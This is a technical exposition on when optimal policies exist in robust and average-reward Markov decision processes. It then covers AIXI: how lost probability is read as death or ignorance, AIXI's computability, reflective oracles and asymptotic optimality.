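Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023) define the worst case as a minimum in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, which assumes that the adversary can attain it. They also assume that the process has a single set of recurring states under every policy and every permitted choice of transition probabilities. *Beyond discounted returns* proves that the minimum exists for stationary policies under this second assumption. The example above violates that assumption because the process can end in either of two states.

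### When the adversary chooses for each action separately

The agent can have an optimal policy even when the worst case is not attained. If the uncertainty set is compact and sa-rectangular, some stationary deterministic policy has the highest worst-case average reward among all policies, including those that use the whole history.

Suppose first that the adversary has finitely many options for each state and action. This covers polyhedral sets, because the adversary only needs to choose among their corners. The agent and the adversary then play a game in which they take turns and see each other's moves. Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman proved in 1969 that both players in such a game have optimal strategies that are stationary and deterministic. If the adversary plays its optimal strategy, the agent faces an ordinary finite MDP, where no history-dependent policy does better than the best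 stationary deterministic one. So no policy can guarantee the agent more than the value of the game, which its optimal stationary deterministic strategy already guarantees.

For a general set, fix ε > 0. There are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and for each one we pick a reply by the adversary that is within ε of the worst case. We then keep only the transition probabilities in these replies and let the adversary combine them freely across states and actions. The original set is sa-rectangular, so it contains all these combinations. By the first step, the reduced problem has a stationary deterministic optimal policy.

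Removing options from the adversary cannot lower any policy's worst case, so no policy guarantees more in the original problem than this one does in the reduced problem. The reduced problem still includes a reply within ε of this policy's original worst case, so the policy guarantees at most ε less in the original problem than in the reduced one. The best stationary deterministic policy is therefore within ε of the supremum for every ε, so it attains the supremum.

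The theorem assumes compactness, but neither step uses it. The same policy is optimal whether we define the average by its limit inferior or its limit superior, and whether we take the limit or the expectation first. It is also optimal against an adversary that can change the transition probabilities in response to the history. Wang and colleagues had compared only stationary policies, which left open whether an agent could do better by using its history.

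### A risk worth taking, but as rarely as possible

The theorem fails for s-rectangular sets. One of the paper's counterexamples has the same structure as a snowball fight. The agent is hiding behind a wall and wants to get home. Its opponent has one snowball and, at each step, throws it with a fixed probability q that the agent does not know.

| | Opponent throws | Opponent does not throw |
|---|---|---|
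| Agent runs | Hit: 0 per step forever | Home: 1 per step forever |
| Agent hides | Home: 1 per step forever | Still hiding: 0 for this step |

If the agent runs with probability ε at each step, its chance of being hit is εq/(ε + (1 − ε)q). This is largest at q = 1, where it equals ε, so the agent secures 1 − ε. The agent can also do well with a deterministic policy, such as hiding until step n and then running. Its chance of being hit is then (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹q, which is largest at q = 1/n. For n = 100, the agent secures about 0.996.

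The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it. While the agent is hiding, its history contains only the number of steps, so a policy is just a list of running probabilities, one for each step. If they are all zero and the opponent never throws, the agent hides forever and earns 0. If any is positive, then for any q strictly between 0 and 1 the agent has some chance of running into the snowball.

For each fixed q, however, an optimal policy earns 1. The agent should run if q = 0 and hide otherwise, but it cannot find out which case it is in because the first throw ends the game.

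The earlier existence proof breaks down at q = 0, where the average drops from 1 to 0 when ε reaches 0.

### The Big Match

Even when an average-optimal policy exists, stationary policies can be useless. *Beyond discounted returns* shows this with a robust MDP based on the Big Match, a 1957 game that David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved in 1968. At each step, the agent either continues or stops. Continuing earns 1 with an unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. Stopping is final and fixes the reward for every later step, at 0 with probability p and at 1 otherwise. A high p therefore favors continuing over stopping.

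| Policy | Long-run average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | p | 0 |
| Stop with the same probability x > 0 at every step | 1 − p | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin at step 1, then either stop at once or never stop | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two rows cover every stationary policy, since even a small x makes the agent stop eventually. The coin toss works because it happens only once, so the policy has to depend on time. The coin-toss policy is also optimal, because every policy earns an average of 1/2 when p = 1/2.

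With discounting, by contrast, a stationary policy is optimal. If rewards for stopping begin one step later, the agent should stop with probability 1 − γ at every step. For γ = 0.99, it takes about 100 steps on average to stop. If p = 1, it earns 1 per step until then and nothing afterwards. Those early rewards make up about half of the total discounted weight, so the policy looks safe under discounting. But they don't affect the long-run average, so the policy's worst-case average is 0. The same happens for every discount factor below 1.

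Blackwell and Ferguson showed that when the adversary in the Big Match can change p in response to the history, the agent can still get arbitrarily close to 1/2 but no longer has an optimal policy. To see why no policy is optimal, suppose that one guarantees 1/2, and take a shortest history after which it stops with some probability x > 0. The adversary can produce this history, then set p = 1 for the next step and p = 1/2 from then on, which gives the agent only (1 − x)/2. So the policy must never stop, but then the adversary can set p = 0 forever and the agent gets 0.

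Against a fixed adversary, letting the policy depend on time is not always enough either. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, add a third option for the adversary, under which the agent earns 1/2 for the step and an attempt to stop has no effect. The adversary must mix its three options in fixed proportions. The single coin toss now guarantees only 0.4375. The agent can restore the guarantee of 1/2 by tossing a coin at every step, trying to stop as long as it lands heads, and never trying again after the first tails. This takes one bit of memory, to record whether tails has come up. Policies based only on the current state and the time cannot get arbitrarily close to 1/2, because their attempts at different steps are independent, which gives the number of attempts the wrong distribution.

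In another of their games, the agent has to react to the adversary's moves. Policies that ignore those moves guarantee at most 1/3, while policies that react to them can guarantee values arbitrarily close to 1/2.

### When no outcome is permanent

All these failures involve states that the agent can never leave. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, find conditions that rule out such problems for s-rectangular sets. They look for a number g and a function h of the state such that, in every state s,

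g + h(s) = sup over action probabilities of inf over Uₛ of E[reward + h(next state)].

If the agent always uses action probabilities that attain the supremum, its expected total reward over n steps is at least ng + h(first state) − E[h(state after n steps)]. There are finitely many states, so h is bounded and the long-run average reward is at least g. Wang and Si show that no policy can guarantee more against an adversary that reacts to the history, so this stationary policy is optimal.

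A solution exists exactly when the gap between the best and worst states' optimal discounted values stays bounded as γ tends to 1. In the Big Match, this gap is 1/(1 − γ), because one final state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. For compact sets, a solution exists if, for every stationary policy of the agent, the adversary can make the process move between any two states that can recur.

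An agent that learns may do better than this against a fixed adversary. One of their examples is the same problem of learning which action leads to the good state, but without discounting and with the bad state worth −1 instead of 0. Rewards again arrive at every second step. The best stationary policy tosses a coin every time and averages 0. An agent that tries one action and then sticks to the good one averages 1/2, the same as if it had known the good action from the start, because one mistake has no effect on a long-run average.

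More generally, suppose that under each permitted choice of transition probabilities the agent can travel between all the states that can recur. It can then get arbitrarily close to what it could guarantee if it knew the transition probabilities before choosing its policy.

### Why Blackwell optimal policies can fail to exist

A Blackwell optimal policy for a robust MDP has the best worst-case discounted value for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy can fail to exist even in a one-step problem with an s-rectangular set. In an example from *Beyond discounted returns*, the adversary chooses p and the agent makes a single choice between two actions:

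| | With probability p | With probability 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 at every step | Nothing |
| Action 2 | 1 at the first step only | 1 at every step from the second |

The unique optimal policy takes action 1 with probability 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 0.444 for γ = 0.9 and 0.495 for γ = 0.99. The best probability changes with γ, so no single policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1. But always tossing a fair coin loses only half a unit of total discounted reward, whatever γ is, so the loss per step becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

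If the set is sa-rectangular, the agent never needs to randomise and can choose from finitely many deterministic stationary policies. But the worst-case values of two such policies can cross infinitely often as γ tends to 1. The paper proves this by adding a second action to the three-state example. Each action has its own set of permitted pairs (α, β), and the boundaries of the two sets cross infinitely often near α = 0.

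We can build such sets by replacing the curve β = α(1 − α) with chains of straight segments between points on it. For action 1, the corners are at α = 1, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, and for action 2 they are at α = 1, 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on. Both chains end at α = 0, and the adversary may choose any point on or below the chain. With the full curve, the worst α moves towards 0 as γ grows. Whenever it passes a corner of one chain, the adversary can do full damage to that action but slightly less to the other. These are the worst-case discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on a per-step scale:

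| γ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8889 | −0.500 | −0.438 | 2 |
| 0.9796 | −0.703 | −0.750 | 1 |
| 0.9956 | −0.875 | −0.848 | 2 |
| 0.9990 | −0.923 | −0.938 | 1 |

The pattern continues forever. At each of these discount factors, any policy with a positive probability of taking the worse action first is suboptimal. A Blackwell optimal policy would therefore have to start with action 1 for certain and also with action 2 for certain, so none exists.

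### What survives, and what definable sets restore

The gap between the two actions shrinks to zero, since both values tend to −1. A policy is ε-Blackwell optimal if, for all γ close enough to 1, its worst-case discounted value times 1 − γ is within ε of the best possible. More generally, every robust MDP with a compact sa-rectangular set has a single stationary deterministic policy that is ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε > 0, although a smaller ε may require a γ closer to 1.

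The proof uses a result from game theory that, for each stationary policy and each ε, the adversary has one reply that is within ε of the worst case for all γ close enough to 1. The worst-case discounted value, times 1 − γ, therefore converges to the worst-case average as γ approaches 1. Because there are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, one with the best worst-case average is also within ε of the best discounted value once γ is close enough to 1. A stationary deterministic policy is ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε exactly when it is average-optimal. For γ above some threshold, every stationary deterministic policy that is optimal under discounting is also average-optimal, unlike in the Big Match. The proof does not show how to compute that threshold.

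An exactly Blackwell optimal policy exists if the uncertainty set is definable. A set is definable if we can describe it by an equation in polynomials and exponentials, possibly with extra variables that we then project away. The only definable subsets of the real line are finite unions of points and open intervals. The chains of segments above are not definable, because each meets the curve at infinitely many separate points.

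If the set is definable, then each stationary policy's worst-case value is a definable function of γ, because taking minima and solving the value equation preserve definability. The difference between two such functions can change sign only finitely often, so each pair of policies has a last crossing. By the same argument as for ordinary finite MDPs, some stationary deterministic policy is Blackwell optimal, and so is any policy that is optimal for some γ beyond all of these crossings.

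Most sets used in practice are definable. They usually contain all distributions within some distance of an estimate, and such sets are definable for common distances such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, Wasserstein distance and the sum of absolute differences. Polyhedral sets are also definable. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) had already given a Blackwell optimality result for sets in which several states share the same unknown factors. Like the argument for definable sets, its proof requires a deterministic optimal policy. In the one-step s-rectangular example, the set is polyhedral and therefore definable, but the optimal policy randomises and no Blackwell optimal policy exists.

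*Beyond discounted returns* summarises the types of optimal policy for finite states and actions as follows:

| Uncertainty set | Discounted | Long-run average | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities | Stationary, deterministic | Stationary, deterministic | Stationary, deterministic |
| sa-rectangular, compact | Stationary, deterministic | Stationary, deterministic | May not exist, but one policy is ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε |
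| sa-rectangular, compact, definable | Stationary, deterministic | Stationary, deterministic | Stationary, deterministic |
| s-rectangular, compact, convex | Stationary, may randomise | May not exist, or may need history and randomisation | May not exist |

The paper recommends sa-rectangular sets based on distances for problems with average rewards, because they guarantee a simple optimal policy. But these sets can make the agent far too pessimistic. In an sa-rectangular version of the snowball fight, the opponent could throw whenever the agent runs and never when it hides. In an sa-rectangular Big Match, continuing and stopping could both earn nothing. Every policy would then have a worst case of 0, so an optimal policy would exist only because all policies were equally bad. When the unknowns are linked, the agent can guarantee almost 1 in the snowball fight and 1/2 in the Big Match.

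## AIXI: existence, lost probability and computability

AIXI starts with a prior probability for each environment in a very large class and maximises its expected discounted reward under the weighted average of these environments. By contrast, a maximin agent gives none of its possible environments more weight than the others.

### The mixture

The class consists of all lower semicomputable environments. An environment is lower semicomputable if a program, given any sequence of actions and percepts, can print larger and larger numbers that converge to the probability of those percepts given those actions. Each number is a lower bound on the probability, but the output doesn't show how close that number is to it.

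Let ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) be the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

where the sum runs over the class. The usual weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, so each extra bit halves the weight.

AIXI is a policy that is optimal in the mixture ξ. Since ξ is itself an environment, AIXI exists if ξ has an optimal policy.

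### Why the environments lose probability

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that no program can list all computable environments whose probabilities add up to 1, though these would be a more obvious class. Some programs run forever without giving a prediction when given certain histories, and no algorithm can find and remove all of these programs.

Even with such a list, the mixture would not be computable. To see this in the simpler case of predicting bits, suppose a computable mixture gave every computable hypothesis a positive weight. A program could then use the mixture to construct a sequence in which each next bit has a probability below 0.6 under the mixture. The mixture would give the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ, which tends to zero. But the hypothesis that predicts exactly this sequence is computable, so it has some fixed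 positive weight w, and the mixture must give the first n bits a probability of at least w for every n, which is a contradiction.

Both problems disappear if the class includes programs that stop predicting. All lower semicomputable environments can then go on one list, and adding up their lower bounds gives lower bounds for ξ, so ξ belongs to the class. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes the same property for prediction without actions. There, the class contains universal elements, each of which gives every sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability that any other element gives it.

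However, these environments are only semimeasures. Suppose a program tosses a coin, prints a percept after heads and loops forever after tails. The percept has probability 1/2, and the other 1/2 is assigned to no percept. The semimeasure loss after a history is the history's probability minus the total probability of its one-step continuations. Since ξ includes programs like this one, it loses probability too.

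### Existence once the value is defined

With lost probability, the expected sum of rewards has no obvious meaning. The recursive value counts every reward that the agent actually receives:

V = Σₜ γₜ · Σₕ r(h) · P(h),

where h runs over the histories of t steps, r(h) is the last reward in h, and P(h) is the probability of h under the policy and the environment.

We can turn this into an ordinary problem by adding an artificial percept, "end", which has reward 0, takes all the lost probability and repeats forever. There are still finitely many percepts, and their probabilities now add up to 1. If rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, the compactness proof for discounted rewards applies. Every environment in the class, including ξ, therefore has a deterministic policy that is optimal after every history. The proof does not use the fact that the environment is lower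 semicomputable.

Hutter originally defined infinite-horizon AIXI with a different value, which Leike and Hutter (2015) call the iterative value in *On the Computability of AIXI*. It adds up the rewards of the first m steps, counting only histories that last m steps, and lets m tend to infinity. A reward therefore counts only if the environment continues forever. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward ε and then zeros forever. An agent that maximises the iterative value chooses ε.

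The existence result is also weaker with the iterative value. If rewards are nonnegative, the value can jump up at a limit of policies but not down, so some policy is optimal from the start. But there may be no policy that is optimal after every history. Suppose the first reward is 1 whatever the agent does. At step 2, a safe action gives zeros forever. A risky action has a 1/2 probability of giving a reward of 1 and then zeros forever, and otherwise the environment ends. With γ = 0.9, the plan to take the risky action is worth (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 at the start, because an early end would also cancel the first reward. The safe plan is worth 1. At step 2 the first reward no longer counts, so the risky action is worth 1/2 and the safe one 0. Leike and Hutter require optimality after every history and cite the discounted theorem for the existence of such a policy throughout the class, but this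 environment is a counterexample with the iterative value.

Below, AIXI uses the recursive value unless stated otherwise.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter use a small example to show how lost probability affects an agent. At each step the agent takes action 1 or 2, and its reward is that number. But whenever it takes action 2, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

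An agent that always takes action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 reaches its reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so its value is the sum of 2 · 2⁻ᵗ · 2⁻ᵗ over t ≥ 1, which is 2/3. Both actions have an expected immediate reward of 1, so the values differ only because action 2 puts later rewards at risk.

This ranking depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 1 when the environment continues. Always taking action 1 is then worth 0, and always taking action 2 is worth 1/3. In an environment that never ends, subtracting a constant lowers the value of every policy equally. When the environment can end, the subtraction makes ending more attractive, because an agent receives 0 after the end and avoids the subtraction. Wyeth and Hutter cite work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on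 the extreme case, in which all rewards are negative and the agent tries to end its own existence.

### Death or ignorance

So far, lost probability has meant the probability that the interaction actually stops. A semimeasure then describes an ordinary probability distribution over both finite and infinite histories, and its loss at a finite history is the probability that the interaction stops there. Researchers often call such an ending "death". An agent that maximises expected utility therefore needs a utility for every finite history. The recursive value uses the sum of the rewards received before the end as that utility.

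Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to treat the lost probability as ignorance. A program that stops giving predictions has not predicted that the world will end. On this view, the lost probability belongs to the possible continuations of the history, in unknown proportions. The *core* of a semimeasure is the credal set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

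For a nonnegative utility u, Wyeth and Hutter define the value under ignorance as the Choquet integral

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the semimeasure of the set of infinite histories with a utility of at least b. For an ordinary probability distribution, this is just the expected utility. For a semimeasure with bounded utility, it equals the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the core. An agent that maximises it is therefore a maximin agent.

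The same number also comes from an ordinary average. Whenever the semimeasure loses probability after a history, we assign that probability to the history's worst continuation, or to continuations arbitrarily close to the worst. In the perilous environment, the result depends on the lowest reward that any percept can carry. If it is 1, the worst continuation after a failure is a reward of 1 at every step. The value C of always taking action 2 then satisfies

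C = ½(1 + ½C) + ½,

so C = 4/3. The first term covers the case in which the agent receives its reward of 2, and the second covers the loss. The ranking is now reversed, because always taking action 1 is still worth 1.

| How the agent treats lost probability | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|
| Death, with no reward after the end | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with 0 as the lowest possible reward | 2/3 |
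| Ignorance, with 1 as the lowest possible reward | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that death and ignorance give the same value if all rewards are nonnegative and 0 is one of them, because a dead agent receives 0, which is then also the lowest reward a living agent could receive. The reward of 0 only has to belong to a possible percept, even if the environment never produces it. Adding such a percept to the perilous environment lowers the value under ignorance from 4/3 to 2/3, so the safe action is best again. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change an ignorant agent's ranking, since the worst case falls by the same amount.

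The last row uses Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities after each history so that they add up to 1. The agent then ignores the risk. AIXI Labs, a safety lab that announced its research programme in July 2026, lists how an ideal predictor should normalise the universal distribution among its open problems. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

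### Utilities other than rewards

Wyeth and Hutter use the death reading to define a version of AIXI for any continuous utility function on finite and infinite histories. They extend each finite history to an infinite one by repeating an artificial "end" percept forever. The earlier result for continuous utilities then implies that an optimal policy exists.

Continuity now also restricts the utility the agent can assign to dying. For any infinite history, the utility of dying after its first n steps must approach the utility of the whole history as n grows. Discounted rewards satisfy this condition because an agent that dies late misses little discounted reward.

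Suppose instead that an agent assigns utility 1 − 1/t to a history that ends after t steps and 0 to an endless one. If it can end the interaction whenever it likes, it faces the undiscounted button problem again, and no policy is optimal. An agent that assigns −1 to every history that ends and 0 to an endless one also has a discontinuous utility, but the utility jumps up at the limit, so some policy is still optimal.

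Under the ignorance reading, the utility function needs to be continuous only on infinite histories. As a finite prefix of a history grows, the utility of its worst continuation then approaches the utility of the whole history, so we need no separate assumption about how the agent values death.

Treating lost probability as ignorance also makes the value easier to compute. If the utility is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the environment is lower semicomputable, then the optimal Choquet value is lower semicomputable. As a program finds more probability for some continuation, less is left for the worst case, so its estimate never falls. Under the death reading with negative rewards, finding that the agent is more likely to survive can lower the estimate. If all rewards are 0 or negative, the value is upper semicomputable but typically not lower semicomputable.

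This advantage doesn't make near-optimal policies easier to compute in Leike and Hutter's results. However, lower semicomputability can help prove that AIXItl, a computable approximation with limits on program length and running time, converges to AIXI.

### An optimal policy that no program can follow

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines the weights. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, we could build a computable environment μ that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 at every step after its first deviation.

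Suppose AIXI acts in μ, with value scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so the value it expects tends to 0. But μ assigns probability 1 to every percept AIXI receives, so μ's weight never falls below its prior weight w, and deviating is always worth at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w, its action is not optimal in ξ, which contradicts AIXI's definition.

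To say how far from computable a policy is, Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy. Its lowest level, Δ⁰₁, contains what a program can compute. The next, Δ⁰₂, contains what a program can compute in the limit. Such a program keeps revising its answer and eventually gets it right, but there may be no way to tell when. Level Δ⁰₃ contains what a program can compute in the limit if it can also consult an oracle for the halting problem, which says whether any given program ever stops. Δ⁰₄ requires a still stronger oracle. These are the levels that Leike and Hutter prove to be sufficient for discounted rewards:

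| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| One that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| AIXI with the recursive value | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| AIXI with the iterative value | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |

The first row also assumes a computable discount function. The iterative value needs an extra level because a reward counts only if the environment never ends, and no finite computation can confirm that. The recursive value counts each reward as it arrives. If rewards are nonnegative, looking further ahead can only increase the total, so a program can approximate it from below. It can do the same for the probability of the history so far, and dividing the total by this probability gives estimates that converge to the recursive value.

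### Ties between actions

In every row, an exactly optimal policy needs one level more than an ε-optimal one because two actions may have the same value. Suppose that after k rounds of computation a program estimates the value of action A as 0.5 + (−1)ᵏ/k and that of action B as 0.5. The true values are equal, so either action is optimal, but a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate will never stop switching between them. It can't rule out at any round that one action is slightly better.

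A rule such as "take A in a tie" doesn't help, because the program would still have to verify the tie, which takes one more level of the hierarchy.

An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid the problem. The program keeps its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than some margin. Because the estimates converge, it switches only finitely many times, and the value of its final choice is within the margin of the best action's. With geometric discounting, a margin of ε(1 − γ) at every step keeps the total loss to at most ε. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent's loss can vanish while its policy remains computable in the limit.

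### When near-optimal behaviour solves the halting problem

Computability in the limit is sometimes the best possible result. Leike and Hutter construct universal machines for which every ε-optimal version of AIXI is Σ⁰₁-hard, so anyone who could compute its actions could also solve the halting problem.

The construction uses an environment ν that behaves like the original mixture ξ until the agent sees a signal that encodes a number n. If the agent then takes action A, it gets a reward of 1/2 at every step. If it takes action B, the environment runs program n. If the program halts, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, and if it doesn't, the agent never receives another percept. ν is lower semicomputable because, after action B, it only has to produce percepts once the program halts.

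The new universal mixture is ½ν + ⅛ξ. Because ν has four times the weight of ξ, the agent's choice depends on whether program n halts. B is better if the program halts and A is better if it does not, in both cases by at least 1/8. An ε-optimal policy with ε = 1/9 must therefore choose correctly for every n.

This hardness result holds for specially chosen machines. The proof that AIXI is not computable holds for all machines, but only for exactly optimal policies.

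### Environments that contain other agents

AIXI's class includes every computable environment, but it generally excludes environments that contain another AIXI. This is because a lower semicomputable environment that loses no probability is computable, and AIXI is not computable. When two AIXIs interact, each may therefore be trying to learn an environment that its class excludes.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, after a condition that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. The problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who expect to meet policies from that class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains the policies that cooperate until step t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A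 Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to this class, the best response may lie outside it.

Giving every program access to an ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem because, as Kusum explains, programs with that oracle still can't compute the best predictor for their own class. A stronger oracle can compute this predictor, but giving programs access to it enlarges the class, and they can't compute the best predictor for the larger class either.

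A reflective oracle closes the gap by randomising some of its answers. Each query asks whether a machine T, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 on a given input with probability above a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if T outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may give either answer, or choose at random.

A machine can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is above 1/2, then 1 − q is below 1/2 and the oracle should always answer no, while if q is below 1/2, it should always answer yes. Both cases contradict the assumed value of q, so the oracle is consistent only when q = 1/2.

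A reflective oracle also removes the semimeasure loss. If a machine may fail to halt, the oracle divides the missing probability between the two outputs, so its answers are as if the machine had a definite probability of outputting 1. This division can be arbitrary, and it may differ between reflective oracles for the same machine.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. At stage k, their algorithm answers the first k queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and checks the answers by running the machines for k steps. If no refinement of its current answers passes the next check, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has finitely many options, and an earlier proof that reflective oracles exist guarantees that some answers pass every check. So the algorithm returns to each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge.

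### Optimal agents that can predict each other

With a reflective oracle, an agent can follow an exactly optimal policy without recognising ties. Suppose it has actions A and B, and values lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

½(V(A) − V(B) + 1),

where V(A) and V(B) are the optimal values after each action. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes A if the answer is yes and B if it is no. If A is better, the answer is certain to be yes, and if B is better, it is certain to be no. In a tie the answer may be random, but then both actions are optimal.

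Every such environment still has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues note that a machine with the oracle typically cannot compute it. Randomising makes an optimal policy computable relative to the oracle, though it does not increase the agent's value here.

It also allows several agents to be optimal at once. In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. No pair of deterministic choices works, because the loser would always rather have shown the other side. Player 1's query is whether player 2 shows heads with probability above 1/2, and player 2's query is whether player 1 shows heads with probability below 1/2. The only consistent answers make both players show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's equilibrium.

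Leike and colleagues state this result for any number of agents in any environment that is computable with the oracle. Each agent has a policy that is optimal given the policies of all the others, even after histories that never occur. For computable environments, these policies are also computable in the limit. The discounted theorem guarantees only that each agent has a best response whenever the others' policies are fixed.

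In this setting, near-optimal behaviour no longer solves the halting problem. Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to work out the oracle's answer about the machine itself and then do the opposite.

### Work since 2025

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, revise that paper in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say the earlier paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game but not each other's strategies. They supply the missing proof by constructing a strategy in the class that, for each other strategy in the class, gives any behaviour at least a constant fraction of the probability that the other strategy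 gives it. An agent can use this strategy to represent its uncertainty about an opponent. They also extend reflective oracles to more than two actions, where the agent compares the best action so far with each remaining one.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that the reflective version of AIXI is easier to approximate than the original. A randomised program can approximate an exactly optimal reflective agent because some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. The best known bound for exact AIXI is Δ⁰₃. The reflective agent still has unlimited computing power, so they consider it unclear how the model would treat an agent that improves itself.

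Two later theories use reflective oracles for agents that predict themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts, and whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* predicts only its own future rewards. These depend on its policy, which depends on its predictions, so the correct predictor has to be in a class that the agent helps to define. A reflective oracle makes this possible, provided the agent may break ties at random.

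In a paper dated August 2026, Kusum studies prediction without actions and the effects of lost probability. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor, which loses probability, can fail to learn this pattern, but its normalised version always learns it. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it too. This predictor also learns patterns that only restrict the probability of the next bit to a computable range.

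## Policies that become optimal in every environment of a class

AIXI's policy is optimal for a weighted average of environments, but it may do badly in the agent's actual environment. A more demanding goal is a single policy that does well in every environment of a class. Such a policy usually can't be optimal from the first step, because the agent has to find out which environment it is in, but it might become optimal over time.

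### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount weights have a finite sum. In this section, the value of a policy at step t is its expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the total weight of step t and all later steps. Without this division, all values would shrink to zero as t grows, and every policy would look optimal in the limit. The gap at step t is the optimal value minus the value of the agent's policy, both taken after the agent's history so far.

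*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards based on the gap between the optimal value and a policy's value. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average gap over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows.

For example, suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. An agent has learned which is better, but still tests the worse one at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With γ = 0.9, its gap returns to about 0.033 at each test, so the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal. But the tests become so rare that the average gap tends to zero.

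### Punished for exploring, or for stopping

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments, if the discount function is computable. Their proof uses two environments, which we can illustrate with γ = 0.9.

In the first environment, going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. The next three steps account for about 27% of the remaining weight, so whenever the agent is about to go down three times in a row, its gap is at least 0.135. If its policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, there must be a step N after which it never goes down three times in a row.

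The second environment is the same, except that going down three times in a row after step N unlocks a reward of 1 for every later step down. The agent never unlocks this reward, so its history is the same in both environments and its value stays at 1/2 or less. An agent that always went down would lose three steps of reward and then earn 1 forever, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the gap is always at least 0.229. The second environment is computable because its program only has to store N.

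No computable policy meets even the weak standard of asymptotic optimality. As in the proof that AIXI is not computable, an environment can run the agent's policy and give a reward of 1 only when the agent deviates from it, so the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is 1 at every step.

### Exploring at random

The first of these results does not extend to randomised policies. A randomised agent can explore infinitely often while its probability of exploring tends to zero. In the example above, suppose the agent goes down at step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently at each step. The probability of three downs in a row from step t is about 1/t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent almost surely finds the hidden reward if there is one. If there is none, its gap still tends to zero, because after any history it is increasingly unlikely to go down in the next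 few steps.

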